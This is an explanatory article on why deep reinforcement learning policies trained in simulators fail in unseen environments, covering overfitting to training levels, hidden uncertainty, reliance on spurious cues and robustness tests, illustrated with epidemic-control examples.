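# Why deep reinforcement learning policies fail in unseen environments, and how to test them before acting on their recommendations

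## Policies, environments and generalisation

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. After each action it receives a number that measures success, and it shifts towards the actions that lead to higher totals. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose the actions. The method has produced programs that play Go and StarCraft II, steer stratospheric balloons and control the plasma in a fusion reactor, and researchers have also applied it to lockdowns, taxes and hospital treatment. Most of the learning happens in simulators, because real trials are slow, expensive or dangerous. Biedenkapp (2026) observes in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* that the results typically do not carry over to settings even slightly different from the training environment.

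### States, actions and returns

The environment is everything the program acts on. At each step it is in some state, and the program, or agent, receives an observation of that state. The observation may leave out a good deal: a health ministry sees hospital admissions, not how many people caught the virus this morning. A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives back a reward, a single number. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the aim is to maximise its return, the total reward with later rewards discounted:

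G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The choice of γ is mostly technical in a game, but it matters more when the outcomes include deaths. With daily steps, a γ of 0.99 gives a death one year from now about a fortieth of the weight of a death today.

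Economists and officials use the word "policy" for something else, such as a tax schedule, an interest-rate rule or a school closure. As Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, they also mean something different by evaluating a policy. A government's rule is part of the environment in which people and firms make their own choices, and evaluating it means asking how they would respond if it changed. In reinforcement learning, evaluating a policy usually means computing its expected return while the environment stays the same. From here on, "policy" alone means the trained rule, and "public policy" means what a government does.

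### The training loop

Suppose an epidemic simulator divides a population of N people into S susceptible, I infected and R recovered. New infections appear at a rate of βSI/N per day, where β is the infection rate, and a tenth of the infected recover each day. *Planning Multiple Epidemic Interventions with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a simulator with this core and further terms for vaccination and lost immunity. Suppose also that the policy chooses once a week how strictly to limit contacts, and that the reward is minus the total harm from infections and restrictions.

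Training starts with a network whose weights are random, so its first decisions are arbitrary. The simulator runs an episode using those decisions and records every observation, action and reward. The learning algorithm then computes the return that followed each action, compares it with the return it had estimated for that situation, and adjusts the weights to make actions that did better than estimated more probable. (Another family of algorithms, which includes Q-learning, estimates the return of every available action and picks the action with the highest estimate.) The adjusted policy runs new episodes, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times, until the developers stop it and freeze the weights. Real epidemics affect this training only through what the simulator's makers built into the simulator.

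A problem with few states needs no network, because a table with one row per state is enough. But *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (Chen and Zilka, 2025) simulates 68,000 people in five groups, and there are almost 10¹⁸ ways to divide them, too many for a table. A network replaces the table with a formula whose weights all states share, so experience in one state changes the choices in others, including states that never came up in training. Without this sharing, a policy could not generalise. The network need not be large, and those in *Deep reinforcement learning for large-scale epidemic control* (2020) had a single hidden layer of 20 units. However, a network produces an answer for any input, sensible or not, and the output doesn't reliably show which.

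### A family of environments

A policy may cope with unfamiliar states of a familiar environment and still fail in a new environment. Researchers study such failures using a formalism called the contextual Markov decision process. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) organises the field around it. A context c is a setting, or a list of settings, that picks one environment out of a family. It can determine the starting states, the rules by which states change, the rewards and what the policy observes, while the available actions stay the same. The context changes only between episodes, and the policy may or may not observe it. In a maze game, the context is the layout. Kirk and colleagues suggest that in medicine it is the patient, since patients react differently to the same treatment.

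Write J(π, c) for the expected return of policy π in context c. The generalisation gap is then

gap(π) = mean of J(π, c) over training contexts − mean of J(π, c) over unseen contexts.

In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, the standard protocol is to train on 200 levels for 25 million steps and then test on the full range of levels. In the epidemic simulator, the natural context is β. The returns below are invented for illustration, but the growth figures follow from the equations for an early outbreak without restrictions.

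| Contexts | β per day | Weekly growth in infections | J(π, c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 2.0×, 4.1×, 8.2× | −10, −14, −18 |
| Unseen, inside the training range | 0.25, 0.35 | 2.9×, 5.8× | −12, −17 |
| Unseen, outside it | 0.50, 0.60 | 16×, 33× | −40, −70 |

The training mean is −14. The mean over unseen contexts is −14.5 inside the range, a gap of 0.5, and −55 outside it, a gap of 41. Both gaps belong to the same policy, so a reported gap means little unless the reader knows which unseen contexts it covers. The larger gap could arise if the policy has learned to wait a week before acting, which loses little when infections double in that week but a great deal when they grow thirty-three-fold.

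A small gap does not make a policy good either. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero. A permanent lockdown would also have a gap of zero if it returned −80 at every infection rate. The gap can be negative when the unseen contexts are easy. At β = 0.10, for example, infections do not grow, so the policy in the table would probably beat its training average. Kirk and colleagues therefore use return in unseen contexts as the main measure and the gap as a supplement. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise aims for high total reward in other environments after training on a limited set.

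When two settings vary instead of one, "inside the range" becomes ambiguous. Kirk and colleagues imagine training in which friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses familiar values in an unfamiliar combination, while a test with friction at 0.2 is outside the range. Similarly, an epidemic policy might have been trained on a fast-spreading virus and on a public that ignores the rules, but never on both together. Kirk and colleagues expect values between familiar ones to be the easiest case. They see no reason to expect standard methods to generalise correctly to values outside the range, unless the designers add prior knowledge or some means of adapting.

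### What can change

A distribution shift is any difference between the contexts a policy was trained in and those it is used in. Sometimes only the policy's observations change, as when hospitals report the same epidemic weekly instead of daily, or a robot's camera sees different wallpaper. A new variant with a higher β changes the dynamics. A new government that gives more weight to schooling changes the reward, so the right action changes even though the disease has not. The policy cannot infer the new goal from infection curves, so somebody has to supply it.

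Other agents may also change their behaviour, as when people obey restrictions in spring and evade them in autumn. Kirk and colleagues note that this behaviour can be treated mathematically as part of the dynamics, but they leave problems with several agents out of their survey because the methods differ so much. Treating it this way also hides the fact that people react to the policy itself. Biedenkapp separates contexts that the environment imposes, such as gravity, from contexts that the agent's own behaviour drives, such as the charge left in a robot's battery. Public patience under a long lockdown seems much more like the battery charge, because it declines during the episode. The standard definition of a context does not allow for such changes.

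Research has not covered these shifts evenly. Of the 55 benchmark environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting state, which includes layouts, 29 vary appearance, 20 vary reward and 19 vary dynamics. Only one varies dynamics alone, and none varies reward alone. They attribute this to engineering, since it is easier to redraw or rearrange a simulated world than to build one whose physics can change. Advice on epidemics or taxes depends mostly on dynamics and on people's reactions, so much of the benchmark evidence is only indirectly relevant to it.

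### Fixed and adaptive policies

Some policies apply the same mapping from observation to action in every context. In a toy example from Biedenkapp, the context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 only when they differ. If both contexts are equally common, a policy that does not know the context can do no better than chance. Real problems are seldom so extreme, and in them such a policy learns what works on average. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) cites experiments on CARL, a benchmark that varies quantities such as gravity and friction. In those experiments, agents without access to the context tended to behave robustly but did not solve every environment optimally.

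Memory helps a policy adapt to a new environment. In the toy case, a single reward reveals the context, so every later choice can be right. The weights stay frozen, so Kirk and colleagues still count this as zero-shot generalisation, meaning success without further training in the new environment, provided the policy adjusts within one episode. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also updates its decision rule. Every ten days, it takes in the latest intensive-care counts, re-estimates the transmission rate and the state of the epidemic, and recomputes the rule in fresh simulations.

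Whoever approves such a system must choose between a policy that keeps learning, which can adapt as an epidemic changes, and a fixed policy, which needs to be audited only once. Kirk and colleagues argue that each update to a policy probably requires repeating the verification. Even a policy that keeps learning must perform reasonably well on its first day.

A policy can do well under varied dynamics without having learned to adapt. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) show why in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* In one of their test environments, a hidden wind pushes an agent across a grid. Knowing the wind improved the prediction of the agent's next position by 0.871 on a logarithmic scale, averaged over all interior positions with every wind equally likely. The improvement was only 0.077 at the positions the agent actually visited, when each position was also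 counted as evidence about the wind. The wind pushes the agent to one side, so its position is a clue to the wind that a policy without memory can use. The agents in this experiment moved at random, and the size of the effect may differ for a trained policy, which would visit other states.

### Three ways to build a simulator

A Go simulator can be exact because the rules fully define the game. For real-world problems, people have to build an approximation. In a hand-built simulator, they write the rules for how the environment changes and choose the numbers from theory, published estimates or judgement. For example, *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation policies* (2020) introduced PandemicSimulator, which follows individuals as they meet at particular places in a community.

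Calibration keeps the hand-written rules but adjusts some of the numbers until the output resembles recorded data. Chen and Zilka fitted their transmission rate to the growth of COVID-19 without interventions and took the death and recovery rates from the literature. Their simulated infection totals were off by 29% for the United Kingdom and 91% for the United States. Two simulators they modelled on earlier reinforcement learning studies did much worse, missing by more than 150 times the observed total in each of six countries, and most earlier studies had made no such comparison. However, a fit to uncontrolled growth does not test the effects or economic costs of closures, and a recommendation about closures depends on both. In Chen and Zilka's simulator, closures act through a formula under which the strictest setting cuts daily contacts from ten to about three, and Chen and Zilka state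 that the economic costs are not calibrated to real ones. They did run a sensitivity analysis, varying the assumed strength of the interventions and measuring how the results changed.

A simulator built as a neural network learns both the rules of the system and their numerical values from data. It trains on recorded transitions to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. In a longer rollout, each predicted state becomes an input to the next prediction, so errors can accumulate. Some simulators combine known equations for one part of the system with a neural network for the rest.

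All three kinds can suffer from misspecification, a structural error that no choice of parameters can fix. For example, Chen and Zilka assume that immunity is permanent, so their simulator cannot produce a wave of reinfections at any transmission rate. They limit it to periods of six or seven weeks because of this assumption.

### From the score to the world

A training score is an average of J over simulated contexts. A ministry needs to know how the policy would perform in one context, its own country over the coming months, and whether that would be better than what the ministry would otherwise do. That context may lie outside the training range, or even outside the simulator's whole family of environments. In the latter case, a small performance gap between two sets of simulated contexts does not show that the policy would work in the real one. Kirk and colleagues' formalism can treat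 reality as another context, but nobody can sample it in advance, and Chen and Zilka call direct trial and error with interventions on a population neither feasible nor ethical.

In simulations of 300 days of the COVID-19 epidemic in England, Iannucci and colleagues' two controllers kept the burden on intensive care substantially below its historical level. England never followed the controllers' advice, so the patient counts under that advice come from a generator that the researchers had calibrated to the same epidemic. The comparison is therefore only as reliable as the generator's predictions for measures that nobody took. For any policy that learned in simulation or from records of other people's decisions, we need to ask when a high score in simulation justifies a recommendation for the real world.

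## Overfitting to a limited set of training environments

A policy can reach a high training score by memorising its training environments. Training makes an action more probable when a high return follows it. The return is the same whether the policy chose the action by a general rule, such as jumping whenever there is a gap ahead, or by memorisation, such as jumping on the 43rd step of level 7. If the training set is small and the network is large, memorisation can be enough for a perfect score.

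If a game always starts in the same position and has no randomness, a network can succeed by memorizing a sequence of button presses. If the levels vary, the network can identify each one by any distinctive detail in the image and then reproduce the route it memorized for that level. On a new level, the details match no training level or the wrong one, but the network still outputs an action.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, showed that agents can memorise levels while learning almost no general skill. They introduced the Procgen suite of 16 games. In one experiment, they trained agents on a single fixed sequence of levels per game. Every episode began on the first level, success led to the next one, and failure ended the episode. Researchers had long trained agents on Atari games in a similar way. In most games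 the agents became competent on the first several levels, though they rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers tested them on levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".

Adding some randomness does not reliably prevent overfitting. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier study of mazes in which random starting positions and randomly repeated actions often failed to stop agents from memorising.

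### How many levels are enough

The 2018 study introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts on the far left and must reach a coin on the far right without touching an obstacle. (The coin's fixed place causes a different kind of failure, which the next section covers.) A generator builds each level from a number, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. Cobbe and colleagues trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on a new level in every episode. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, then played unseen levels from the same generator without further learning. The researchers ran the experiment five times, with new training sets each time.

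The ninth agent played about two million levels. If the other agents' episodes were about as long, the agent trained on 100 levels played each level about 20,000 times. The table shows the percentage of levels solved in CoinRun and a second game, RandomMazes, by the larger of the study's two main networks.

| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, unseen | Mazes, training | Mazes, unseen |
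|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| New level every episode | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

After training on 100 levels, the CoinRun agent solved nearly all of them but a third fewer of the new levels. The gap almost disappeared with 16,000 training levels. In the mazes, where the agent sees only a small patch around itself and has to remember where it has been, this took 128,000 levels. The number of training environments needed therefore depends on the task. The network also limits how much additional levels help. A smaller, older network matched the larger one on unseen CoinRun levels when both were trained on 100 levels, but it reached only 90% with unlimited levels.

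The Procgen study ran the same test on 16 games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training and unseen levels. In many games, the training score also rose once the set was large enough, whereas in supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) it usually falls as the set grows. The same happened on a harder version of CoinRun in the 2018 study, where the training return was 14.0 with 100 levels, 10.4 with 1,600 and 15.2 with about 410,000, while the return on unseen levels climbed from 2.2 to 15.2. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise in training scores to an implicit curriculum, in which agents learn skills on the easy levels in a large set and carry them over to hard ones.

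### Training in a single simulator

Robot control researchers often have no level generator and train policies in one simulated body with one set of physical constants. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) tested such policies under noise or altered physics. On five standard tasks, they trained 12 policies per setting, identical except for random seed, and averaged 20 test runs for each.

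In Walker2d, a two-legged figure has to walk. Policies trained with PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and without added noise earned an average return of 3,724 in the undisturbed simulator. Adding moderate noise to the observations lowered their return to 2,522, and doubling the noise lowered it to 938. Changes in mass, friction, gravity and wind did less damage, lowering the average to 2,462 at the larger setting.

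Zhao and colleagues also compared seven variants of PPO on each task under four kinds of disturbance to see whether the variant with the best training return is the one to choose. In 18 of the 20 combinations of task and disturbance, variants with higher training returns tended to be less robust, with correlations ranging from −0.95 to about zero. The correlation was positive in the other two. Seven variants are too few to make any single correlation reliable, but the direction is consistent enough to make training return a poor basis for choosing.

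Smaller networks often generalised better in these tasks, whereas larger ones did in CoinRun. This may be because a large network can learn something general from thousands of levels, but learns mostly the simulator's details when trained in a single simulator. The more recent *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* found the same weakness. PPO's return rose steadily in its one training environment, but its return under altered mass, friction or gravity soon stopped improving or became unstable.

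### Dangerous failures after perfect training

An average return does not show how a policy fails. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) separated harmless failures from dangerous ones in five-by-five grids with walls, one goal and one lava cell. Reaching the goal earned +1, entering the lava earned −1, and an episode that reached neither within 50 steps ended with a reward of 0. They counted running out of time as acceptable and entering the lava as a catastrophe.

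Kenton and colleagues found that an agent can perform perfectly in training and still fail dangerously in testing. They trained a DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, until it converged on its training maps, then tested it on new maps from the same generator. Lava had the same colour and effect on every map, so only the arrangement was new. Even after training on 1,000 maps, the DQN walked into the lava on some unseen ones.

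Two additions reduced the number of catastrophes. One averaged the estimates of nine separately trained networks, so that a single network's overestimate of a fatal move had less effect. The other was a classifier that had learned which moves led straight into lava and blocked them. But with more than 100 training maps, the agent with the classifier solved fewer new maps than the plain DQN, possibly because the classifier also blocked safe moves.

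In a simplified CoinRun with 10 to 200 training levels, combining five agents did not significantly reduce falls into lava. OATML, the Oxford research group that ran the experiments, says this is likely because a jump takes about five steps to land and the character cannot change course in the air, so letting several agents vote at each step can produce a sequence of moves that none of them would have made alone. With only 10 training levels, disagreement among the five agents helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead, and Kenton and colleagues propose using it to call for human help. But one step before landing is too late to prevent a fall, and disagreement was less helpful for predictions over longer periods.

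### Why the best policy in training can be a poor one

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that RL policies face a further problem, which better features alone would not solve. They imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map, or it can walk round looking through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. After training in a limited number of zoos, it reads all their maps perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is the better policy, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

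Nothing is hidden in these zoos, because the map gives the exact location. But a finite set of training maps is consistent with several ways of reading a new one, and the robot cannot tell which is right before it reaches an enclosure. For the robot, then, the location is effectively hidden. Ghosh and colleagues state this precisely. Let D be what the agent could learn from its training contexts, and let P(M | D) be the probability, given D, that the true environment is M. The expected return of a policy π at test time is then

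J(π) = Σ P(M | D) · J(π, M), summed over all environments M that remain possible.

Each test episode is therefore equivalent to one in which somebody draws M at random and places the agent in it without revealing the draw. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of decisions with hidden information. Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP because M is hidden only by the agent's lack of knowledge.

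For example, an agent might have to find a goal behind one of two doors. Given everything in D, the goal is behind door 1 with probability 0.6 and behind door 2 with probability 0.4. A wrong try uses one step, and the agent can try again.

| Rule | Tries if door 1 is right | Tries if door 2 is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose door 1 | 1 | never succeeds | no finite average |
| Choose at random each time | 2 | 2 | 2 |
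| Best rule without memory (door 1 with probability 0.55) | 1.82 | 2.22 | 1.98 |
| Try door 1, remember a failure, then try door 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

The third row comes from minimising 0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), where q is the probability of choosing door 1. At the minimum, the probabilities of choosing door 1 and door 2 are in the ratio √0.6 to √0.4, which fits the general formula that Ghosh and colleagues derive for rules without memory. This rule is only very slightly better than tossing a coin, while remembering one failed try saves more than half a step.

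If the agent had only one try, always choosing door 1 would be correct, because it succeeds 60% of the time and no other choice does better. Ordinary image classification allows only one try, so the problem does not arise there. With repeated tries, the same rule fails on every try in 40% of cases. Training does not correct this, because the network eventually learns the right door for every training context. Its first try then always succeeds, so it never has a failure to remember, and a policy with a fallback gets the same return as one without.

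Ghosh and colleagues reproduced this with pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent had to name the category, lost one point for each wrong answer, and could guess up to 20 times. After training on 10,000 pictures, a DQN that misclassified a new picture repeated the same wrong answer until it ran out of guesses. One modified version guessed at random after its first mistake, and another tried the categories from most to least likely. All three had the same training score, but both modified versions did better on new pictures.

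Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, found something similar in games. PPO produces a probability for each action, and the tester can either draw actions from those probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Procgen's Miner game, drawing actions gave a return of 5.93 on unseen levels, against 1.17 for random play. With the same network and levels, always taking the most probable action gave 0.60, which is worse than random play. Keshari suggests that a policy that always takes the most probable action may repeat a failing route that random moves would eventually leave, but did not isolate the cause. In the game FruitBot, however, always taking the most probable action did better in all six runs.

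Memory helps with the doors because a wrong try wastes only a step. When a wrong step is fatal, as in the lava grids, the agent cannot try again, and by the same mathematics caution can be the better policy. Ghosh and colleagues construct two equally likely environments, A and B, with three actions. The first action earns 1 in A and −2 in B, the second earns −2 in A and 1 in B, and the third always earns 0. The first two each lose half a point on average, so the third is best overall, even though it is not the best action in either environment. An agent that learned the ideal behaviour for each environment separately would have no reason to consider it.

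A policy can be optimal in nearly all possible environments and still perform badly on average. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 99% of environments and loses 199 points per step in the other 1%. A policy that always takes this action is optimal in 99% of environments but loses 1 point per step on average. Choosing between this action and doing nothing with equal probability would lose half as much.

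The equivalence holds only if the initial probabilities are right, and nobody can compute them exactly for environments that consist of images, so Ghosh and colleagues tested an approximation. They trained four policies on overlapping samples of 200 Procgen levels, penalised disagreement between them, and combined them into one policy that kept any action at least one of them favoured. The combined policy beat PPO on unseen levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. When they cut the maze game to 50 levels, PPO's return on new mazes fell during training to below that of the untrained network, while the combined policy avoided this decline. These gains are useful, but they come from a rough approximation and do not show how much of the generalisation gap in other problems is due to this kind of uncertainty.

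### Does wider training remove the problem?

One could argue that the uncertainty exists only because the agent trained in too few environments. With enough zoos, only one way of reading the map would remain possible, and the POMDP would become an ordinary problem again. The last row of the CoinRun table supports this. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that general agents need training in environments with different rules, and that more practice or more tasks under the same rules can't replace it.

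Keshari (2026) also found that agents trained longer on the same levels did no better on new ones. The agents trained on 200 levels of Heist, a Procgen game about collecting keys to reach a gem. As training went from 8 million to 25 million steps, the share of training levels solved rose from about 44% to 69%. The share of unseen levels solved stayed at about 30%, close to the 32% that random play solves. The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so the number of steps was not the only change, but in neither setting did the agents do measurably better than random play on new levels.

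Recent tests of training in more environments mostly concern language models that use software or solve reasoning problems, and the gains are uneven. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) increased the number of synthetic training apps from 240 to 969, and performance on 149 test apps improved at each stage, but the same method had built the test apps. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that results on unseen tasks improved when it went from 50 to 75 training environments, and improved less when it went from 75 to 85. It describes this as diminishing returns, but the second increase added only 10 environments and the first added 25, so the comparison does not establish whether returns diminish.

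In two studies, the variety of training problems mattered more than their number. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) reports that training a small language model on 50 reasoning environments raised its average score from 49.2 to 50.2, and using 300 raised it only to 50.4. Combining the environments into larger composite problems raised the score to 50.8 with 50 environments and 51.9 with 300. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) kept the number of training problems at 20,000 but spread them over four kinds of task instead of one, which improved results in mathematics, a subject outside the training data.

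Even a large set of training levels can also lack the kinds an agent will later face. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) tested agents on 12 human-designed levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Agents trained on randomly generated levels solved none of them. Agents trained with the best method for choosing or modifying levels based on the agent's performance solved 11, with success rates on those levels from 29% to 100%. A random generator may almost never produce the arrangements a human designer would, in which case generating more levels does little to help.

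How a system describes its surroundings also matters. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) studied continual learning, in which an agent faces one changed task after another. They tested two methods that rely on a learned simulator, or "world model". They trained each method in one room of a grid world, then tested how well it predicted the next state in three other rooms without further learning. Turning and moving forward worked the same way in all four rooms.

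When the input was the agent's direction and its coordinates on the whole map, prediction errors grew in the new rooms, especially as the coordinates moved further outside the training range. When the input was direction and the distances to the nearest obstacles, the errors stayed much closer to their training level. When the input included both coordinates and distances, the errors were in between. Mesbah and Wu also shifted the training room by 26 or 39 cells and changed nothing else. The coordinate-based predictions still got worse, although every wall was in the same place relative to the agent.

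This experiment measured one-step prediction errors, which do not necessarily lead to lower returns. It also used only one training room, so it did not directly test the effect of training in more rooms, and Mesbah and Wu call the distance input an optimistic case because they designed it to be insensitive to such shifts. Still, the experiment suggests that a system using coordinates might need to train in rooms all over the map to learn what a system using distances can learn from one room. An epidemic policy could face the same difficulty. If it trained on raw hospital admissions in a region of one million people, admissions in a country of 60 million would fall far outside its training range, while admissions per 100,000 people might be similar in both places.

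Some researchers combine wide training with memory, which the door example supports. *METTA* (2026) adds a memory that updates while the policy is in use. On Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, it outperformed other methods by up to about 40% in success rate on task families absent from training. But the benchmark allows several practice episodes in each new task. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which builds on the epistemic POMDP, points out that exploring at test time has a downside. With the doors, it adds 0.4 of a step on average, but for a patient it might mean a course of the wrong drug.

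Scale has largely solved the generalization problem in CoinRun, where the same generator supplies unlimited training levels and the test levels. There is no such supply of real epidemics or economies. A simulator can produce a million epidemics with different infection rates, but they all share the simulator's errors, and the policy gets no practice with anything the simulator leaves out. A small gap between training and test performance also does not mean that the remaining failures are mild. The CoinRun agent trained on unlimited levels still failed on almost 2% of new ones, and a failure in CoinRun can be a harmless timeout or a fatal collision.

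## Reliance on cues that hold only in training

The CoinRun agent that trained on a new level in every episode solved 98% of unseen levels, but the coin was at the far right of every level. An agent that simply runs to the right would score about as well as one that looks for coins, so the score does not show which behavior the agent learned. The coin causes the reward, while the right-hand end of the level is a cue that accompanies the reward in training without causing it. Testing on more levels from the same generator would not distinguish the two behaviors, because the cue holds in every such level.

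To see why, take two policies that apply the same rule, one to the cause and the other to the cue, and suppose that cause and cue agree in every state the policies meet in training. Both policies then choose the same actions, pass through the same states and collect the same rewards:

J(π_cause, c) = J(π_cue, c) for every training context c.

Training returns therefore don't distinguish the two policies, and neither does a test on unseen contexts where the cue still holds. Which policy the agent learns depends on which feature the network picks up more easily. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although the training reward had not favoured colour over shape.

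An epidemic simulator can contain the same ambiguity. If a constant share of infected people get tested, reported cases and hospital admissions rise and fall together, and a policy that receives both may learn to rely on reported cases alone. If testing later declines, reported cases can fall while the epidemic grows, causing such a policy to lift restrictions at the wrong time.

### How a policy creates its own cues

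In the examples so far, the designer built the cue into the environment. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes cues that come from the agent's own behaviour, an effect it calls policy confounding. As training goes on, the agent behaves more habitually and visits fewer of the states it could reach. Features that vary independently across the whole environment may be perfectly correlated in the states it still visits.

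Their main example is a small maze called Frozen T-Maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or a purple signal, and it has to walk to the goal of that colour at the far end. The right goal earns +1, the wrong one −1, and each step costs 0.1. The agent always sees its own location but sees the signal only at the start, so the network also receives a record of past observations. The habit forms and fails in five steps:

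1. Early in training the agent wanders and may reach either goal after either signal. It can choose correctly only by using the remembered signal.
2. It learns the quickest routes, which are to go up at once after a green signal and down at once after a purple one.
3. From then on, whenever the agent is on the upper route, the signal was green. Its location predicts the correct goal as well as the signal does.
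4. The network stops using the signal after the first move. The training return stays the same, so nothing corrects this.
5. In the test, a patch of ice in the middle makes the agent slip from the upper route to the lower one, or the reverse. Its location now points to the wrong goal, and choosing that goal costs 2 points compared with the right one.

Suau and colleagues define confounding as a difference between observing and intervening. The reward at the green goal is always +1 when the trained agent gets there by following its own policy, but it can be +1 or −1, depending on the signal, when somebody puts the agent there. To check that the network had stopped using the signal, they also swapped its colour in the recorded observations. After 10,000 training steps, the swap strongly affected the agent's choice in the upper right corner. After 100,000 steps, it had no effect there, though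 its effect at the starting position had grown.

The agents in this maze trained with PPO, which learns only from the current policy's episodes. Their return in the icy maze rose at first, then fell once they settled on their routes. DQN did much better because it also learns from a store of older experience, which still contains the early exploration. It did well in the icy maze with a store of 100,000 steps, but with 10,000 its return there fell too. The maze is tiny, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the effect is in realistic problems.

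Time can become a cue in the same way. If every episode starts in the same place and the agent always makes the same moves, it can infer where it is from the step number alone. An epidemic planner that takes the calendar date as an input could come to rely on the date similarly. Suppose that in training it always closes schools in week 3, and infections always fall by week 6. It may learn to reopen schools in week 6 regardless of infections. If a parliament then delays the closure by two weeks, the planner may still reopen them in week 6, while infections are rising.

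### Slightly unfamiliar states

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well an agent plays outside the states it usually visits. They rebuilt the Atari game Amidar so that they could change one detail at a time. In Amidar, the player runs along a grid, earns points for each new segment and avoids five enemies. The researchers trained a DQN in the normal game and then started it in other states. These included states reachable in normal play, such as positions from human games, and unreachable ones, such as a board with one to four segments already filled in or a different starting tile.

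In one case, filling in a single segment cut the agent's score to about a tenth, even though it left less of the board to cover. After changes like this, the agent mostly stood still, and many episodes ended before it had covered any segment. The altered games were not much harder in themselves, since DQNs trained with filled-in segments reached 77% of the normal score and those trained with random starting tiles reached 90%.

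Witty and colleagues also found that the network consistently overestimated the return to come in unfamiliar states, while in the normal game its errors were small and centred on zero. A high estimate was therefore no sign that the agent would play well. When they compared the activity of the network's last layer across states, the states in which the agent did worst lay far from any in its training data. If the network had represented the board segment by segment, one filled segment should have made only a small difference to that activity.

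The experiment does not identify the cue the agent relied on. Amidar always starts in the same position and its enemies follow a fixed timetable, so an agent that had memorised a route would fail in much the same way.

### Easier games, lower scores

An agent may score lower in a changed environment only because the environment is harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests agents on Atari games changed in ways that should make them easier or keep them equally difficult. In Pong, the computer's paddle moves up and down with the ball, so an agent can use the paddle's position to judge where the ball is. In one variant, the paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, which removes this cue without changing how the ball moves.

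The table shows typical scores before and after five changes. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. IMPALA, a method for training on many games in parallel, uses a more complex network here than the other two methods.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing: the agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
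| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Space Invaders: shields three pixels further right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

For comparison, 128 people each learned one of 15 games, played it for 15 minutes, and then played a changed version. Their scores rose in 13 games and fell in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, one of the more robust methods, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15. People always played the changed version last and could keep learning as they played. This probably explains part of their improvement, but it does not explain why the agents got worse.

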